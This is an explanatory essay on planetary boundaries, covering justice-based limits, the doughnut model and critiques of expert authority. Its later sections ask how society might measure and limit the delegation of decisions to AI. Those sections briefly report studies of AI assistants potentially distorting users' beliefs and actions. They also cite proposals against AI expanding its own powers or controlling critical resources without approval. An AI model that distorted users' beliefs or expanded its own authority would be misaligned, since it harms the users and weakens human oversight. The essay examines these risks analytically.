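The 2023 paper "Safe and just Earth system boundaries" considers justice towards other species, between generations, and among people alive today. A stable planet benefits other species and future generations, but people alive now can suffer badly long before the planet becomes unstable.

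For climate, the commission set the safe limit at 1.5°C above the pre-industrial temperature and the just limit at 1.0°C. It graded the danger at each level of warming as follows:

| Warming | Likelihood of passing tipping points | Exposure to significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0°C | Low | Moderate |
| 1.0–1.5°C | Moderate | High |
| 1.5–2.0°C | High | Very high |
| Above 2.0°C | Very high | Very high |

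Both limits are at the point where the grade changes to "high". To grade exposure, the researchers estimated how many people would face three dangers:

- an average annual temperature above 29°C, which is beyond what people have historically lived with
- a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C on at least one day a year (this measure combines heat and humidity, and at 35°C the human body can no longer cool itself)
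- a rise in sea level that would flood the land where they live, either by 2100 or over the following centuries

At 1.0°C of warming, tens of millions of people faced extreme wet-bulb temperatures. At 1.5°C, more than 200 million could face unprecedented average temperatures, and more than 500 million live on land that the sea would eventually flood.

The researchers concluded that warming must stay at or below 1.0°C to avoid exposing tens of millions of people to significant harm. But they also estimated that tens of millions were already exposed at 1.0°C, so their criterion, read strictly, implies a lower limit.

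Exposure also differs from harm. The estimates could be too high because they ignore sea walls and migration, which could protect many people. They could also be too low because they use the population of 2010 or 2020, without later growth, and ignore most other effects of warming, such as drought. The researchers left out how poverty and ill health make some people more vulnerable than others.

#### Two judgements about risk

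The gap between the just limit of 1.0°C and the safe limit of 1.5°C depends partly on how much risk people accept. The study rates the likelihood of triggering tipping points, such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet, as "moderate" once warming passes 1.0°C. Someone who accepted only a low likelihood would set the safe limit at 1.0°C, the same as the just limit. The 2009 boundary of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide also corresponds to about 1°C, so Rockström led one group that put the safe limit near 1°C and another that put it at 1.5°C. The later group acknowledged that others might want to take less risk.

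In the notation used earlier, the commission's rule is

B = min(F⁻¹(a), H⁻¹(h))

Here a is the accepted risk of crossing a threshold and h is the most harm that people will tolerate.

The world had already warmed by 1.2°C when the study appeared, and its authors doubted that warming could return to 1.0°C in the foreseeable future. Their just limit is therefore more useful as support for adaptation and compensation claims than as a target governments could soon meet.

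### How the aim moves other limits

Haze shows the same pattern as climate. To protect regional monsoons, the commission kept the safe limit for a region's optical depth at 0.25 to 0.50. To protect people's health, it set a limit of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. This is stricter, because it corresponds to an optical depth of about 0.17.

For nitrogen, protecting people directly allows a looser limit than protecting ecosystems. The commission's figures are for surplus nitrogen from farming, the part that harvested crops do not take up. Keeping the surplus to 61 million tonnes a year would protect rivers, lakes and land ecosystems, while 117 million would be low enough to keep groundwater fit to drink. The actual surplus was 119 million tonnes, barely over the limit for drinking water, but it would have to fall by almost half to meet the limit for ecosystems. The commission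 combined the two aims and arrived at 57 million tonnes, presumably because groundwater needs the stricter protection in some places.

The choice of aim also changes the number of limits crossed. The commission found that the world had crossed seven of the eight safe and just limits it quantified globally. With safe limits alone, the count would have been six, because warming of 1.2°C had crossed the just limit for climate but not the safe limit of 1.5°C.

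The world had not crossed the eighth limit, which is for the difference in haze between the hemispheres. But this global measure does not show how polluted the air is in a particular city, and 85 per cent of people breathe air with more fine particles than the commission's health limit allows. Such pollution causes an estimated 4.2 million deaths a year.

The commission assessed each river against its own limit instead of relying on a total across basins. People alter river flows by about 3,550 cubic kilometres a year, less than half of what would be allowed if every river were altered up to its limit. The commission still counted the limit as crossed because rivers on a third of the world's land are altered beyond their limits. It also mapped where several limits are crossed at once, and found that at least two are crossed on 52 per cent of the land, where 86 per cent of people live.

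The harm criterion covers damage from environmental change but not damage from measures to prevent that change. A farmer who loses access to water or fertiliser because of a limit may be harmed as badly as one who loses a crop to drought. The researchers acknowledge that people could stay within the limits by unjust means, and they call for redistribution, liability and compensation. They describe their just limits as necessary but not sufficient for justice.

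### The doughnut and its social minimum

In 2012, Kate Raworth, an economist then at the charity Oxfam, proposed a different way to include justice. She kept the planetary boundaries as an outer ring and added an inner ring of minimum standards for food, health, education, housing, energy and other needs. In the doughnut-shaped space between the rings, everyone has enough without putting the planet at risk.

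Fanning and Raworth (2025), in *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, used 35 indicators to track both rings from 2000 to 2022. Over that period, the world's economic output more than doubled, but deprivation fell only modestly. It would have to fall five times as fast for everyone to have their needs met by 2030. Fanning and Raworth report that billions of people still lack essentials and that humanity is overshooting at least six of the nine planetary boundaries (quoted in Socialist Standard, *The Doughnut revisited*, 2025). Their data end before the Potsdam Institute counted ocean acidification as the seventh boundary to be crossed.

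Social shortfall and ecological overshoot are concentrated in different countries. In a comparison based mainly on 2017 data, the Environmental Change Institute at Oxford reports that the poorest 40 per cent of countries bear most of the shortfall, while the richest 20 per cent contribute disproportionately to the overshoot.

The social minimum can conflict with the environmental maximum, because growing more food and supplying more energy put pressure on the planet. Let m be the smallest pressure at which everyone's basic needs can be met, and B the environmental limit. The space inside the doughnut exists only if

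m ≤ B

Cleaner technology and a more equal distribution both lower m. Biermann and Kim cite a 2018 study, co-written by Fanning, which found that no country meets its people's basic needs at a level of resource use the whole world could sustain. This finding does not prove that m is greater than B, since a country could do better than any has done so far. The Earth Commission described a safe and just "corridor" between minimum access and maximum pressure, but it did not calculate the minimum in its 2023 study.

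In the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *As global economy doubles in two decades, progress to end poverty is slow*, Raworth blames the 2025 results on a "fixation on pursuing endless GDP growth", especially in the richest countries. The figures show that growth on its own has been a slow way of ending deprivation, but not how poor people would have fared if the economy had grown less.

The geographer Noel Castree similarly argues that Rockström's call for a more equal world does not follow from the research on planetary boundaries, because it rests on a judgement about inequality. The Earth Commission partly met this objection by stating its principles of justice before deriving limits from them, so readers who reject the principles can see which limits would change.

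### Who chose the acceptable risk?

Biermann and Kim object to how scientists gained the authority to set limits for everyone. The 29 people behind the 2009 proposal were mostly men and natural scientists. They held senior posts in rich countries, and none came from the global South. They did not systematically consult governments or civil society, although their limits could have profound consequences for both.

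Presenting a number as a natural limit can also shift power from officials to experts. When officials set a maximum for pollution in a river, they can weigh clean water against jobs and other needs. Biermann and Kim argue that if experts describe the same maximum as a boundary set by nature, officials are left only to enforce it. This made little difference for the ozone layer, because governments hardly disagreed about restoring it. The forest limit is more contentious because countries that still have most of their forest would have to keep it, while European countries cleared much of theirs centuries ago and grew rich on the farmland.

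The Earth Commission was partly an answer to such criticism. Future Earth chose the members after an open call for nominations and tried to balance gender, region and expertise. According to Biermann and Kim, about a third of the members were based in developing countries. The 2023 study's 51 authors were less diverse. Five list an institution in China, two in India, one in Ghana and one in Kenya, and the other 42 list institutions in richer countries. None lists one in Latin America.

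Biermann and Kim also point out that the commission has no mandate from the United Nations and that its early supporters included the World Economic Forum, which business leaders help govern. They would leave global targets to treaty conferences, where poorer countries have a vote.

A vote does not guarantee a fair result, however. Biermann and Kim themselves note that governments agreed on a limit of 2°C although low-lying island states feared they would not survive that temperature. The unelected Earth Commission proposed a limit of 1.0°C, which would protect those islands far better. Fair representation is still valuable, partly because people are more likely to accept a limit if they had a say in it. The commission cites experiments in which people at a disadvantage insisted on fairness even at the risk of large losses.

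#### A single humanity

Brand, Muraca and colleagues (2021) object in *From planetary to societal boundaries* that the framework treats humanity as a single actor without a history. Humanity has crossed seven boundaries, but a subsistence farmer contributed less to this than the owner of a private jet. People also have different needs and face different dangers, so they may reasonably disagree about what counts as safe.

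The objection is stronger for some limits than for others. A wet-bulb temperature of 35°C endangers anyone who cannot escape the heat, but the harm from a lost forest or a dry river depends on who relied on it and what else they can live on. The commission partly addresses this problem by considering the most vulnerable, although its global totals do not show which groups within a country suffer most.

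Brand and colleagues think the framework favours technocratic remedies because it measures environmental damage without explaining what drives it. They attribute the damage to unequal power and capitalist economies' dependence on expansion, and think better environmental management would leave both in place. But they credit Rockström and colleagues with avoiding the "technocratic hubris" of prescribing how much humanity may consume.

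The Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries as Power Grab* is harsher, accusing experts of using supposedly hard ecological limits to take decisions away from the public. But any attempt to do so had little success with governments, which left planetary boundaries out of both the final declaration of the Rio+20 conference in 2012 and the Sustainable Development Goals of 2015.

### The reply that politics chooses the pathway

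The boundary scientists reply that they describe the physical conditions for a safe planet and leave decisions about how to meet them to the political process. Steffen and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the framework "does not dictate how societies should develop", and that political decisions must take equity into account.

This is largely true of the pathways. A country could cut its emissions through nuclear power, wind farms, higher taxes or lower consumption, and the carbon dioxide limit does not favour any of these. But the reply does not cover deciding where to set the limit, which comes between describing the planet and choosing a pathway.

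Steffen, Rockström and Costanza acknowledged in 2011 that the position of a boundary is "a normative judgment, informed by science but largely based on human perceptions of ..." (quoted in Pickering and Persson, *Democratising planetary boundaries*, 2019). Describing the planet accurately does not give anyone the authority to make that judgement for other people.

A stricter limit also leaves the politicians who accept it with far fewer options. When warming is at 1.2°C, a limit of 1.5°C still allows some emissions. A limit of 1.0°C allows none, and people would eventually have to remove carbon dioxide from the air or cool the planet in some other way.

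In the same 2011 article, the three scientists wanted an institution with authority above individual countries to make sure that the boundaries were respected, and compared it to a "global referee on the planetary playing field". This proposal is political, although scientists may campaign for it like anybody else. The publicity for the 2023 study was also political. The press release for *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* said that leaders were urging governments and companies to adopt the limits, although the study itself had offered them as a proposal for further debate.

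### Limits that societies set for themselves

Brand and colleagues propose *societal boundaries*, limits that people set on themselves through democratic debate. Scientists would take part in the debate alongside people with other kinds of knowledge. Brand and colleagues see setting these limits as a form of freedom, because a society that decides how much is enough no longer has to follow an economic demand for endless expansion. They also define freedom as the right not to live at others' expense. Allain (2026) argues that better-known ideas such as planetary boundaries and the doughnut have overshadowed other ways of thinking about limits.

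Self-limitation suits problems like the overuse of a shared lake, where the people who set the limit also bear most of the consequences. It works less well for carbon dioxide, because a society can democratically choose a high limit for its own emissions and leave others with much of the damage. Countries choose their own climate pledges under the Paris Agreement, and the world is still heading for well over 2°C of warming. Brand and colleagues could reply that those pledges did not come from the deep democratic process they have in mind.

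Their definition of freedom would rule out such a choice, but applying it requires knowing when one society's emissions begin to harm another. That takes climate models and exposure estimates much like the Earth Commission's. Societal boundaries can therefore change who decides how much harm is acceptable, but experts still have to estimate that harm.

### Dividing the work between experts and the public

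Pickering and Persson try to preserve both expert warnings and public choice. Persson was one of the 29 scientists behind the 2009 proposal. The two distinguish planetary *boundaries*, which scientists develop in dialogue with others, from planetary *targets*, which governments negotiate. They start from the principle that people affected by a decision should be able to take part, or be represented, in a discussion that substantially influences it.

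They do not want to confine scientists to the facts. Values already enter when researchers decide which variable to measure, since different variables lead to different limits. Experts should remain free to warn about risks that they consider unacceptable, as long as they are open about the values behind the warning. Applied to climate, this division of work could look as follows:

1. Scientists estimate the likelihood of passing tipping points and the number of people in danger at each level of warming.
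2. They say which risks they would not accept, and why.
3. Citizens debate how much risk and harm to tolerate, and scientists answer their questions.
4. Governments negotiate a target and explain how it reflects the debate.
5. All of them return to the question when the evidence or people's values change.

The Earth Commission's grades of likelihood and exposure would help with the third step, because they show the risks people would be accepting at 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0°C of warming.

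Public debate can still leave a minority unprotected. The 200 million people who could face unprecedented heat at 1.5°C are about 3 per cent of the population used in the estimate. The majority could sympathise with them and choose 1.5°C anyway. Future generations will live with the rising seas but cannot take part in the debate. Protecting either group would require a limit on harm that majorities cannot simply vote away, similar to constitutional protections for basic rights. The commission's harm criterion could be a starting point, but people would still have to agree on how much harm is too much.

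## Measuring delegation to AI against a reference period

Planetary boundaries set limits on changes that build up from ordinary choices, such as ploughing another field or burning another tank of petrol. People are also handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems one at a time, with no agreement on how many they can safely hand over. To set a limit the way the boundary scientists did, people would need a quantity to measure and a reference state to compare it with.

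### What counts as delegation

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system's output take effect without a person making the decision. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a program that can operate other software, assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent reads the error logs, changes the settings and resubmits the job, so the scientists have delegated those decisions. If it only proposed new settings and a scientist decided whether to use them, it would be giving advice.

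*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) ranks AI systems by autonomy. At level 0 a system only answers prompts, and at level 1 it uses tools with a person's confirmation. At level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3 it acts for long periods with authority to affect the outside world, and at level 4 it can acquire resources or start other agents. Delegation begins at level 2, in the steps between checkpoints. The scale describes what a system may do, so it doesn't show how many decisions people actually leave to it.

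Several recent works connect AI with planetary boundaries, but they are about its effects on the environment and society. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) examines AI's use of energy, water and raw materials, and calls for its development to stay within planetary boundaries. The preprint *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proposes a tenth boundary for the waste heat from AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) uses Kate Raworth's doughnut to show how AI might improve health and education while worsening inequality and climate change.

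Delegation to AI is a separate question from AI's environmental impact. An AI system could decide every welfare claim in a country while running on clean power, and one that makes cartoons could use a great deal of electricity without deciding anything important.

No published work appears to define a safe operating space for delegation. Among the closest proposals, Toh and Jain build on the "SAFE AI Operating Point", a ceiling on how capable and autonomous any one system may become. It does not limit the total that a society delegates or use a past period as its reference. The comparison that follows is therefore new, and planetary boundaries scientists have not endorsed it.

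### Why anyone would want a limit

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. In their account, all three serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because none of the three can run without human work.

Taxation is an example of how this second kind of influence could disappear. A government funded by taxes from its citizens has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If companies replace workers with AI, wages shrink and the government comes to depend on taxing AI profits, so it has less reason to look after people whose work it no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

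Each step in handing decisions to AI can look sensible. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers may save money, and a rival that keeps a person in charge of every order may lose customers. People might even grow richer for a time while their influence shrinks, so they could not tell from their incomes that they were losing it. If they then asked the state to share out the wealth from AI, they would become more dependent on a government that needed them less.

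The argument depends on a forecast by Kulveit and colleagues that AI will compete with people in nearly all mental work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would keep whatever work AI could not do, and some of their influence with it.

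Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value people must forgo under a limit, the stronger their incentive to get round it, and countries that refused to delegate could fall behind those that did. Even a temporary limit requires some measure of delegation, because without one nobody will know when to apply it.

### Candidate control variables

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These measures are specific to the economy, but a control variable for delegation in general would also have to work in hospitals, courts and armies.

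#### The share of decisions

The most direct measure is the share of decisions that take effect without a person. Let wⱼ be the importance of decision j, and let aⱼ be 1 if no person makes it and 0 if someone does. The delegated share is

D = Σwⱼaⱼ / Σwⱼ

The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a bank's software approves 990,000 card payments while its staff decide on 10,000 loans. If every decision counts equally, the bank has delegated 99 per cent of them. If a loan counts 1,000 times as much as a payment, the share falls to 9 per cent, and no fact about the bank determines which weight is right.

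The measure also counts any human approval as a human decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests for approval may start to grant them by habit, keeping authority in name only. If q is the fraction of human decisions that involve real judgement, the effective share is

D* = 1 − q(1 − D)

If an office formally delegates 20 per cent of its decisions, but its staff think properly about only a quarter of the rest, its effective share is 80 per cent. Managers could estimate q by planting mistakes among the requests and counting how many the staff catch.

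Delegation can also spread without anyone deciding to extend it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) gives the example of a company that adopts a system to summarise documents and later treats it as an independent check on them. A register of approved uses would not show this change.

Delegating a high share of decisions to AI isn't harmful in itself. In the negotiations studied in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people strongly preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, but groups gained most when the AI negotiated on their behalf. A limit based only on the share of decisions delegated would have ruled out the arrangement that produced the largest gains.

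#### Whether people can undo the decision

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, put more weight on reversibility. For each person or system, they define the fraction of its decisions that it may carry out with no real chance for outsiders to reverse them. They want this fraction to be zero for AI wherever reversal would be very difficult, as with military force, binding legal judgments or the shutdown of critical infrastructure. They would also keep AI from directly controlling critical resources, such as weapons and energy systems, and from expanding its own powers without approval.

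They give a simple reason for caution even when AI rarely makes mistakes. If each of N actions independently has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each action carries a one-in-a-million risk of error, the probability of at least one error is about 10 per cent over 100,000 actions and 63 per cent over a million. An error rate that looks negligible for one decision can therefore be unacceptable across all the decisions a society makes.

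Reversibility is a better guide to danger than a count of decisions, but Shu and Wei present a theory without data, and people would still have to decide how difficult a reversal must be before a decision counts as irreversible. Judging decisions one at a time also misses the gradual loss that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A firm that replaces a clerk can rehire them, but if so many firms replace their clerks that nobody enters the profession for 20 years, the country cannot quickly rebuild it.

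#### Resuming human work

A more practical measure would be how long people would need to take over again if an AI system fails or they stop trusting it. This time matters only in relation to how long they can do without the service. A hospital may need to restore its drug checks within minutes, but a film website could manage without recommendations for months.

Organisations could measure the time by switching their systems off in a drill. A planned drill would probably give too low a figure, because staff would be ready for it and only one organisation would need help. The figure could also stay low for years and then jump when the last experienced employees retire.

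Changes in how well people work without AI would give an earlier warning. In 2025 *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

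Not every lost skill matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out that sailors who can no longer steer by the stars have lost little control over their lives, because they have satellite navigation, though they do need some way to manage if the satellites fail. People would therefore have to choose which tasks they want to be able to do unaided, and a limit on lost skill would apply only to those tasks.

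#### Dependence on a few models

When many organisations rely on the same AI model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one hospital fails each year. If all the hospitals share one model and a single flaw causes every failure, they all fail together about once in 1,000 years and none fail in the other years. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case there is no unaffected hospital to take the patients.

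Let sₖ be the share of delegated decisions that depend on model k. Economists use a sum of squares to measure the concentration of a market, and it would work here too:

C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Six models with equal shares give a C of 0.17. If one model has half the decisions and the other five have a tenth each, C rises to 0.30.

Usage figures are harder to find than performance figures. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* lists six companies in the top tier of a ranking based on human votes in March 2026. The top four companies' models were so close that people would be expected to prefer the first to the fourth in only about 53 per cent of comparisons. An organisation could probably switch between such models without losing much quality. That would help if one company failed, but less if the models shared a flaw from training on similar data.

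### What the current figures measure

Companies have published more figures on AI's share of the work for software than for any other field. Google has put the share of its new code written by AI at 25, then 50, then 75 per cent. When chief executive Sundar Pichai announced the first figure in October 2024, he said that engineers reviewed and accepted the code. Under the definition used for delegation, none of this code is delegated if the reviews are careful, and almost all of it is if they are not. The published percentages don't show how careful the reviews are.

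Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has reported a similar share. The figure was 80 per cent in The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90 per cent in The Decoder's. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, accounted for 4.5 per cent of public software changes on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. This measure ignores the size of each change, so correcting a spelling mistake counts as much as adding a new payment system.

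Both outlets report that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose writing code once took 80 per cent of a project's time and reviewing it took 20 per cent. If AI made the writing instantaneous, the project would go five times faster, and any further gain would require spending less time on review. A company in that position has a strong incentive to approve code less carefully or to let AI review it.

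Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public tests show what AI can do, but only evidence from inside companies can show how much it speeds up AI development. On one public test, which requires a model to reproduce published research from its code and data, the success rate rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

Sharma and colleagues, who include Anthropic researchers, studied private use instead. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort what users believe, what they value or how they act. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

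Some users asked Claude for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. They still made the final decision, so a delegated share would count every message as a human decision. Yet some later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Influence over a decision can pass to AI even when a person formally makes it.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what a user did afterwards. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who gave feedback. Users also rated the moderate or severe cases above average, so user satisfaction is a poor safeguard against such harm.

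A world total would hide large differences between countries. Anthropic found that Claude use was 4.6 times the level expected from the working-age population in Singapore and 0.2 times the expected level in Nigeria. These figures cover one company's product and measure use, not delegation. In a later report, Anthropic added a measure of how much autonomy users give Claude, which is closer to a suitable control variable. Stanford HAI warns that the data needed to track AI's impact are not keeping pace with the technology.

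### Which period could play the Holocene's part?

None of these figures can serve as a reference state. The feedback data on Claude cover about a year, and Google's figures begin in 2024. Both series start after AI assistants had come into wide use, and both rise. Using them as a baseline would be like starting the carbon dioxide record in 1990 and treating the first few readings as natural.

A reference period would have to come from before these records. The Holocene argument suggests three tests for choosing one: whether conditions were stable, whether people did well in them, and whether present institutions depend on them. Three periods are plausible candidates.

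| Period | Was delegation stable? | Did people do well? | Do present institutions depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1950 | Yes, at zero | Very unevenly | Partly: courts and parliaments took shape then |
| About 1950 to 2010 | No, automation spread slowly | Better, but still unevenly | Largely |
| About 2010 to 2022 | No, automated recommendations and trading grew | Much as they do now | Mostly formed earlier |

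The years before computers offer the cleanest baseline, since no delegation to AI was possible, but they show little about how much delegation is safe, just as the absence of synthetic chemicals before industry invented them does not show safe levels for each. The Holocene record is more informative because ice cores also preserve the unstable climate that came before it. Kulveit and colleagues write that the importance of human participation is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". The rentier states are only a partial substitute for that missing evidence, since people still run their ministries and armies.

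Kulveit and colleagues offer a measure for the later twentieth century that, much like Holocene temperature, is fairly stable. They report that the share of US economic output that pays for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Many economists think it has fallen since about 2000, but by far less than the argument about AI predicts it would if machines replaced most workers.

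The labour share measures income, not control. It could stay at 60 per cent while computers took over every hiring and production decision, as long as people still did the physical work. It could also fall because a few shareholders grew richer, with no AI involved. A stable labour share supports the claim that the economy has long needed workers, but it doesn't show who made the decisions.

The most convenient reference period would be 2010 to 2022. Companies may still have records from which researchers could reconstruct how they made decisions, and the institutions of the time were much like today's. The period would be a reasonable conventional zero point, like the 1964 to 1980 ozone layer that Rockström and colleagues used in 2009. But a period can be a useful starting point for measuring change without being a state worth preserving, and little over a decade of rapid automation is weak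 evidence of what a society can sustain.

#### Control was never evenly held

Treating any of these periods as the desirable state would idealise human control. In 1900 New Zealand was the only self-governing country where women could vote in national elections, and much of the world lived under colonial rule. Humans made all the decisions, but most of the people affected had no part in them. Anyone who defends human judgement therefore has to explain whose judgement is worth protecting.

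Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that governments run by people have seized property and committed genocide. But they argue that even a tyrant needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. On this view, the past is worth preserving because this dependence limited abuse, although the limit often failed.

Elected governments also delegated a great deal to other people. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from American administrative law, which regulates how Congress hands power to expert agencies that it cannot fully supervise. Congress must give an agency a clear principle to follow, the agency must give its true reasons and consider public comments, and courts can check whether it did. Under such rules, a society can hand over decisions it doesn't fully understand and still keep some control over them.

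#### Institutions that need a person

These rules work partly because agencies consist of people, and penalties such as fines, dismissal and prison depend on someone minding them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* describes how a scientist is more careful because mistakes can affect her future. When an AI agent makes the same mistake, its operators can change or disconnect it, but the agent doesn't face consequences as she does.

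Some soldiers and police officers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that expects refusals has a reason not to give the order. If it replaced its soldiers and police with machines that always obeyed, this restraint could disappear without any change in the law.

Other institutions now depend on automation. Banks could not check every card payment for fraud by hand, just as farmers could not feed today's population without synthetic nitrogen. Returning to zero delegation would break these services, so no single past period can be the desirable state for all of them. Each service needs its own argument about which decisions require a person.

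Caputo suggests that people may need to keep a leading role in military uses of autonomous AI and in setting the most important risk limits. He sees a better case for letting AI decide how a company divides its safety testing among risks, with a person approving large changes.

Bail decisions are harder. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may do better than biased or inattentive judges at choosing which defendants to release before trial. A country that cared only about errors might delegate these decisions entirely, while one that thought defendants were owed reasons from an accountable person would keep the judge, even if that meant more mistakes.

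## Could limits on delegation to AI be set in the same way?

A limit on delegation may still be possible without a convincing reference period, since the carbon dioxide limit was not based on the Holocene record alone. The boundary scientists' method would involve looking for a threshold, or for a harm that worsens as people delegate more, and setting the limit at the cautious end of the range in which the danger becomes serious.

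### Doctors working without AI

Loss of skill is a harm that researchers have begun to measure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study of four Polish clinics described earlier. The clinics' software marks possible growths on a screen, and a doctor decides what to do about them. This is strictly advice rather than delegation, but doctors may still leave part of the searching to the software.

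The clinics introduced the software at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Detection fell by 6 percentage points, but the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

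AI may not have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the result. Detection also fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates were high partly by chance.

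The examinations done with AI give some support to the workload explanation. Doctors found growths in 25.3 per cent of them, compared with 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced. A loss of unaided skill would not by itself explain a lower rate with AI, but a heavier workload could lower the rates both with and without it. The difference could also be due to chance.

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

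| Phase | Six experienced doctors | Seven inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After AI was removed | 27.2% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths. Those may be mainly what the Polish doctors missed, since they found as many advanced growths per examination as before.

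The statistical ranges also overlap. The Polish study estimates that the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI were 0.53 to 0.89 times their earlier level. The Norwegian range for experienced doctors is 0.76 to 1.12, so a 15 per cent fall in the odds would fit both studies.

Other evidence is scarce. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) covered three years at a single centre, with 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors with good detection rates kept improving without AI, and the others did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that improvement from experience over such a long period could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

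None of these studies is enough to set a limit, because none shows how much skill doctors lose at each level of AI use. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, they used it in about half of their examinations, and nobody compared this with using it in a fifth or four-fifths. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning clinics to use AI on different shares of their working days.

A health service would also have to choose a standard. Okumura and colleagues class doctors as high detectors if they find growths in at least 25 per cent of examinations. If a service required doctors to reach that rate without AI, the Polish doctors as a group would have met the standard before the software was introduced but not afterwards. A service could set this rule even if there were no threshold at which skill suddenly collapses.

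van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that losing some skills can be acceptable. When software reliably does part of a task, doctors can put more effort into the rest, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining or choosing the right treatment. The danger arises if they can no longer manage when the software fails or misleads them. The letter recommends regular practice with AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Those records could serve as control variables. In their published reply, the Polish researchers described their own study as a way to generate hypotheses.

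### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems can also fail abruptly. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that an investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in a market that was already falling.

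The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The company had once made a sale of similar size using human traders and programs that took account of price. That sale took more than five hours, while the one in May 2010 took about 20 minutes.

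The feedback between selling and volume resembles the processes behind environmental thresholds, but it can't be used to determine a safe share of automated trading. Programs had also done much of the trading on earlier days without a crash. On 6 May investors were also worried about Greek government debt, and buyers were scarce. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing fake orders that day. Experts still disagree about how much each factor contributed. If there was a threshold, its position depended on market conditions as well as the amount of automation.

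An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares that rise or fall too quickly. These limits apply to price movements, which exchanges can measure directly, and do not restrict how much traders automate.

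### When AI research feeds on itself

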